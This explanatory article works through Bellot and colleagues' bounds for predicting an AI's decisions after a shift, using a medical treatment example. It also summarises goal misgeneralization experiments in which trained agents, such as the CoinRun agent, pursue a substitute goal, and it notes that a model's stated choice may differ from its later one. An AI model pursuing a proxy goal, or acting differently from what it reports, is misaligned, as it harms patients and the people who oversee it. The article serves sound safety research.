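Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable in a new situation if at least one decision is not optimal under any world model that fits its observed behaviour, so that the predicted choice set is smaller than the menu. They call it strongly predictable if the same single decision is optimal under all of those models, so that the set has only one member. Weak predictability can be enough for a safety engineer if the decision it excludes is the dangerous one.

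To find out whether the AI is predictable, we need the lowest and highest recovery rates it could expect from each treatment. Setting blood pressure to $z$ makes no difference to patients who already had that value. The AI knows how they respond, so it must expect at least those who recovered in training to recover again. It could believe anything about the rest, from no recoveries to a recovery for every patient. The expected recovery rate is therefore between

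$$P_d(z,\,Y=1)\quad\text{and}\quad P_d(z,\,Y=1)+1-P_d(z),$$

where $Y=1$ means that the patient recovers. For tablets the range is 20 to 80 per cent, and for injections it is 40 to 100 per cent.

The preference gap of one decision over another is the first decision's expected utility minus the second's, both computed in the AI's world model. Its smallest possible value is the lowest expected utility of the first minus the highest of the second. For injections over tablets this is $0.4-0.8=-0.4$, and for tablets over injections it is $0.2-1=-0.8$. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

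The first theorem in the paper extends this to an AI that sees some context $c$, such as a patient's symptoms, before it decides. An observer can rule out decision $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$\frac{P_d(c,\,z,\,Y=1)}{P_d(c,z)+q_d}\;>\;\frac{P_{d^*}(c,\,z,\,Y=1)+q_{d^*}}{P_{d^*}(c,z)+q_{d^*}},$$

where $q_d=1-P_d(z)$ is the share of training patients whose blood pressure the drug would have changed. Without context, both denominators equal 1 and the condition reduces to the comparison we have just made. The bound is sharp, because Bellot and colleagues construct a world model that fits the data and reaches it.

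Now suppose that 80 per cent of the training patients had been in the higher range, instead of 40 per cent, and that injections still cured everyone in that range and tablets cured half. The AI must then expect injections to cure between 80 and 100 per cent of patients taking the second drug, and tablets between 40 and 60 per cent. The preference gap for injections is at least 0.2, so we can predict that the AI will give injections, even though we don't know what it believes about the patients whose blood pressure the drug has raised.

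With these recovery rates, the observer can rule out tablets once more than two thirds of the training patients are in the higher range. In general, the share must exceed $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the difference between the treatments' recovery rates in that range (0.5 here). Since $e$ can't be more than 1, more than half the patients must already have had the blood pressure that the drug imposes. This assumes that the treatment itself doesn't affect blood pressure. The method can therefore rule out a decision only if the new environment imposes on everyone a condition that was already common in training.

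Context can weaken a prediction. Suppose the AI also sees whether a patient feels dizzy, and half of the training patients in the higher range did, with the same recovery rates as the rest. For a dizzy patient taking the second drug, the lowest expected recovery rate with injections and the highest with tablets are both two thirds, so we can't rule out tablets. This is because the AI might believe that the drug makes everyone whose blood pressure it raises feel dizzy. Those patients are a fifth of all patients, but they would then be a third of the dizzy ones. If the drug can't change the context, such as a patient's age, and the AI knows this, we can use the simpler calculation within each age group.

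### One better alternative is enough

With more than two decisions, an action can be suboptimal under every compatible utility even though no single alternative is better under all of them. That can't happen here because the AI's beliefs about each treatment can vary separately, so the observer only has to compare the treatments' ranges.

If three treatments had ranges of 60 to 80 per cent, 50 to 70 per cent and 20 to 40 per cent, we could rule out the third, because its best case is worse than the worst case of either of the others. We couldn't predict which of the other two the system would choose. To predict a single decision, we need a treatment whose worst case is better than the best case of every other.

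The formula uses only what happened to patients after each treatment, not how often the AI chose it, so a randomised trial of the two treatments would supply the same numbers. The AI's choices are still useful for checking the assumptions. An AI that kept giving tablets in training, where injections cured more patients, either wasn't grounded or wasn't maximising recoveries.

An observer who has only the AI's own records needs the AI to have tried every treatment in every context. An AI that always takes its best action leaves no record of how the alternatives would have worked. Bellot and colleagues suggest that the observer could use records from a period when the AI was still exploring.

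### Training in several hospitals

An AI that has learned in several environments has less freedom in what it can believe about a new one. Suppose a new hospital controls both its patients' blood pressure and their diet. The AI has trained in one hospital that controls only diet and another that controls only blood pressure. Each hospital's records give a range for each treatment:

| Where the AI is grounded | Recover with tablets | Recover with injections | Smallest gap for injections |
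|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital that controls diet | 25–65% | 60–100% | −0.05 |
| Hospital that controls blood pressure | 15–55% | 50–90% | −0.05 |
| Both | 25–55% | 60–90% | 0.05 |

Neither hospital's records alone rule out tablets, but together they do, because the AI's beliefs must lie within both ranges. The lowest rate for injections comes from one hospital and the highest rate for tablets from the other. In the paper's second theorem, the observer tries every such combination and keeps the one that gives the largest lower bound.

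Bellot and colleagues prove that knowledge from an environment where someone controlled part of what will change can only tighten the bounds. They state that the combined bound is sharp for any number of environments, but their proof covers only two. With more than two, the bound is still safe to use, but it might not exclude every decision that the data rule out. The AI must have trained in all of these environments. An observer can use records from a hospital the AI knows nothing about to learn how patients respond there, but not what the AI believes.

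### Changes that nobody has fully described

So far the AI has known exactly what would change, but a hospital may only be able to warn it that blood pressure will work differently in the new population. Bellot and colleagues' third theorem shows that the observer then can't rule out any decision, however many training records there are. The preference gap between any two decisions can be anything from −1 to 1.

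In the medical example, the AI could take the warning to mean that every patient's blood pressure will move to the other range. No patient in the records was observed in both ranges, so the AI can believe that tablets will now cure everyone and injections no one, or the reverse. The result applies to an AI that knows about the change. An AI that hasn't noticed may carry on as before, like an agent that still takes L because it doesn't know that the destinations have swapped.

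We can use partial information to bound the AI's expectations. Suppose the hospital knows that 90 per cent of the older patients it expects are in the higher range, compared with 40 per cent in training. It gives the AI this figure but can't explain what causes the difference. For an older patient in the higher range, the bounds are as follows.

In the original example, at most 80 per cent of all patients would recover with tablets if their blood pressure were in the higher range. So tablets cure at most 80 out of every 90 older patients whose blood pressure is in that range. Similarly, at most 60 per cent of all patients would fail to recover with injections, so injections cure at least 30 out of 90. The gap for injections is therefore at least $\frac{30}{90}-\frac{80}{90}$, which Bellot and colleagues report as −0.55.

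The same calculation for tablets over injections gives −1, which is no constraint. But that calculation allows injections to cure 100 patients out of 90, and correcting this raises the bound to −0.89. This fourth theorem isn't sharp and may fail to identify a predictable AI, as its authors acknowledge. In the variant where 80 per cent of the training patients were in the higher range, the gap for injections is still at least 0.11, so the observer can rule out tablets without knowing why blood pressure is higher in the new population.

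Bellot and colleagues also show that an observer can never tell from behaviour whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of another group. The observer can learn more about the AI's beliefs about harm. In the original training environment, the AI must put the chance that a patient would recover with tablets but not with injections between 0 and 40 per cent.

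### Imperfect knowledge and imperfect choices

Real systems are unlikely to have every probability exactly right. Approximate grounding allows the AI's beliefs about the training environment to differ from the truth by up to a chosen amount. Bellot and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 on the total variation distance, so the AI's probability for any event can be wrong by at most 10 percentage points. They generated random beliefs within this limit, and the smallest preference gaps they found were −0.55 for injections over tablets and −0.88 for tablets over injections.

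Random sampling will usually miss the most extreme beliefs. We can find them by lowering the AI's estimate of the better-looking treatment by 0.1 and raising its estimate of the other by 0.1, as far as the data allow. The true minimums are −0.6 and −0.9. If we rely on a sampled minimum just above zero, we could rule out a decision that the AI might take. In the variant, errors of 0.1 in both estimates reduce the smallest gap from 0.2 to 0, so we could no longer rule out tablets.

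An AI might also fail to choose the better of two treatments when the difference between them is small. To allow for this, the observer requires the preference gap to exceed a threshold $\lambda$ instead of zero. With exact grounding, the observer can still rule out tablets in the variant if the AI reliably notices differences smaller than 0.2. Under softmax choice, the observer could never rule out an action completely.

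Other assumptions also narrow the range of beliefs. If the AI believes that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, it will treat patients who were already in the higher range as representative of all patients. It then expects injections to cure every patient taking the second drug and tablets to cure half, so we can predict that it will choose injections even in the original example. Bellot and colleagues make this assumption only among patients with the same value of some other recorded variable, and show that this weaker version also tightens the bounds. The observer needs a reason to think that the AI shares the assumption, since the AI could fit the training data without it.

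### When the goal is uncertain as well

An AI trained to increase recoveries might instead learn to pursue something that usually accompanies recovery, $Y^*$, such as a good result on a particular blood test. Because of this possibility, the compatible set contains combinations of a goal and a world model, and the utility is uncertain again.

Bellot and colleagues assume that when a patient recovers, the AI's own goal is also met with a probability of at least $\alpha$. The smallest preference gap for injections over tablets is then at least

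$$\alpha\,P_{\text{injections}}(z,\,Y=1)-1.$$

With $\alpha=0.9$ this is −0.64, and the corresponding bound for tablets is −0.82. The observer only needs to know how the two goals are related in training, because the bound allows for any relationship among patients whose blood pressure the drug changes.

This bound can never rule out a decision, because a probability minus 1 is never positive. The condition only concerns patients who recover, so the AI's goal could also be met for every patient who doesn't. Such an AI would have no reason to prefer the treatment that cures more people.

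We can fix this by adding a condition for the other patients. Suppose that when a patient doesn't recover, the AI's goal is also unmet with a probability of at least $\beta$. The smallest gap for injections is then at least

$$\alpha\,P_{\text{injections}}(z,\,Y=1)+\beta\,P_{\text{tablets}}(z,\,Y=0)-1.$$

In the variant, $\alpha=\beta=0.9$ gives $0.72+0.36-1=0.08$, so the observer can rule out tablets without knowing exactly what the AI wants. The table compares the smallest gaps under each assumption, using the exact values for approximate grounding.

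| Assumption | Injections over tablets, original | Tablets over injections, original | Injections over tablets, variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, and pursues recovery | −0.40 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| Beliefs wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.60 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Goal met in 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 | −0.28 |
| Goal also unmet in 90% of failures | −0.46 | −0.82 | 0.08 |

### An agent that ran past the coin

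A well-known experiment shows how a trained system can pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end.

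In training, getting to the end always meant getting the coin, so an agent with either goal would have played perfectly. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided the obstacles, so it hadn't lost its skill at the game.

They obtained similar results in other games. They trained one agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned to follow colour instead of shape. Another agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

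Even after the shift, the CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted more than one goal. It might have been trying to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end of the level, though the researchers' further experiments favoured moving right. They also mention that an agent trained with the coin always in one place might not recognise it elsewhere. If so, its mistake could lie in its beliefs instead of its goal.

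The agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test when the coin had been in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agent coped with coins in any position. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning in the test levels, without rewards, generalised to the right goal. A forecast based on what such an agent learned in training could fail, because its goal or beliefs may change after deployment.

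We can compare these results with Bellot and colleagues' bounds by treating the agent's route through a level as a single decision. If the coin is always at the end in training, the agent has no experience of a coin in the middle. The bounds then place no limit on what it expects from either route, so an observer can't rule out that it will run past the coin. An observer who had assumed that the agent wanted the coin and understood the level would have predicted wrongly.

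When the coin is placed randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the bounds barely change, because they exclude a decision only if more than half of the training cases resemble the new one. Yet the agent's behaviour has already improved greatly at 2 per cent. The bounds cover every goal and belief that fits, but a training method tends to produce some of these much more often than others. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents are likely to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or easier to pursue. Someone who knew these tendencies could make a more precise forecast than the bounds allow, but with less certainty.

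Bellot and colleagues calculated their examples without training a system, and work that tests their bounds on a trained system is hard to find. Langosco and colleagues' experiments test whether training determines the goal, not whether the bounds hold. To test the bounds, researchers could train many agents in a simulated environment where the bounds exclude an action, then change the environment and count how often the agents take that action. Any agent that took it would have broken at least one of the assumptions behind the bounds.

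### Does the AI have a world model?

The whole approach assumes that the AI can be described as an agent acting on a consistent causal model. On a poster about the paper, Bellot and colleagues write that theorists have shown this description is justified if the agent can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment, has rational preferences over interventions, or performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple tasks.

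The proof for the last of these conditions assumed that the agent could observe everything relevant about its environment and never randomised. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes both assumptions. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, since they often have to act on incomplete information and many randomise.

These results are less helpful for the medical AI. If an agent performs well across a wide range of environments, its world model has to be close to the truth, and an observer who knows how the environments work can predict its choices without wide bounds. The bounds are most useful for an AI that has trained in only one or two environments. But we have less reason to believe that such an AI has a causal model at all, unless we can show that its preferences over interventions are rational. It might have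 learned a rule such as "give injections", which would work perfectly until the second drug arrived.

Bellot and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They assume unlimited data, so an observer with a small sample has to add a margin for estimation error. Their causal models don't include feedback, such as when a treatment changes a patient's blood pressure, which then changes the next treatment. They also don't use anything the AI says about what it would do. An observer could ask a language model which treatment it would choose, but the model might later choose differently.

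The AI may also follow rules that maximising expected utility doesn't capture. Suppose its developers had trained it never to give a treatment that could cause a severe allergic reaction, and injections occasionally cause one. In the variant, the observer would rule out tablets because injections cure more patients, but the AI would give tablets to everyone.
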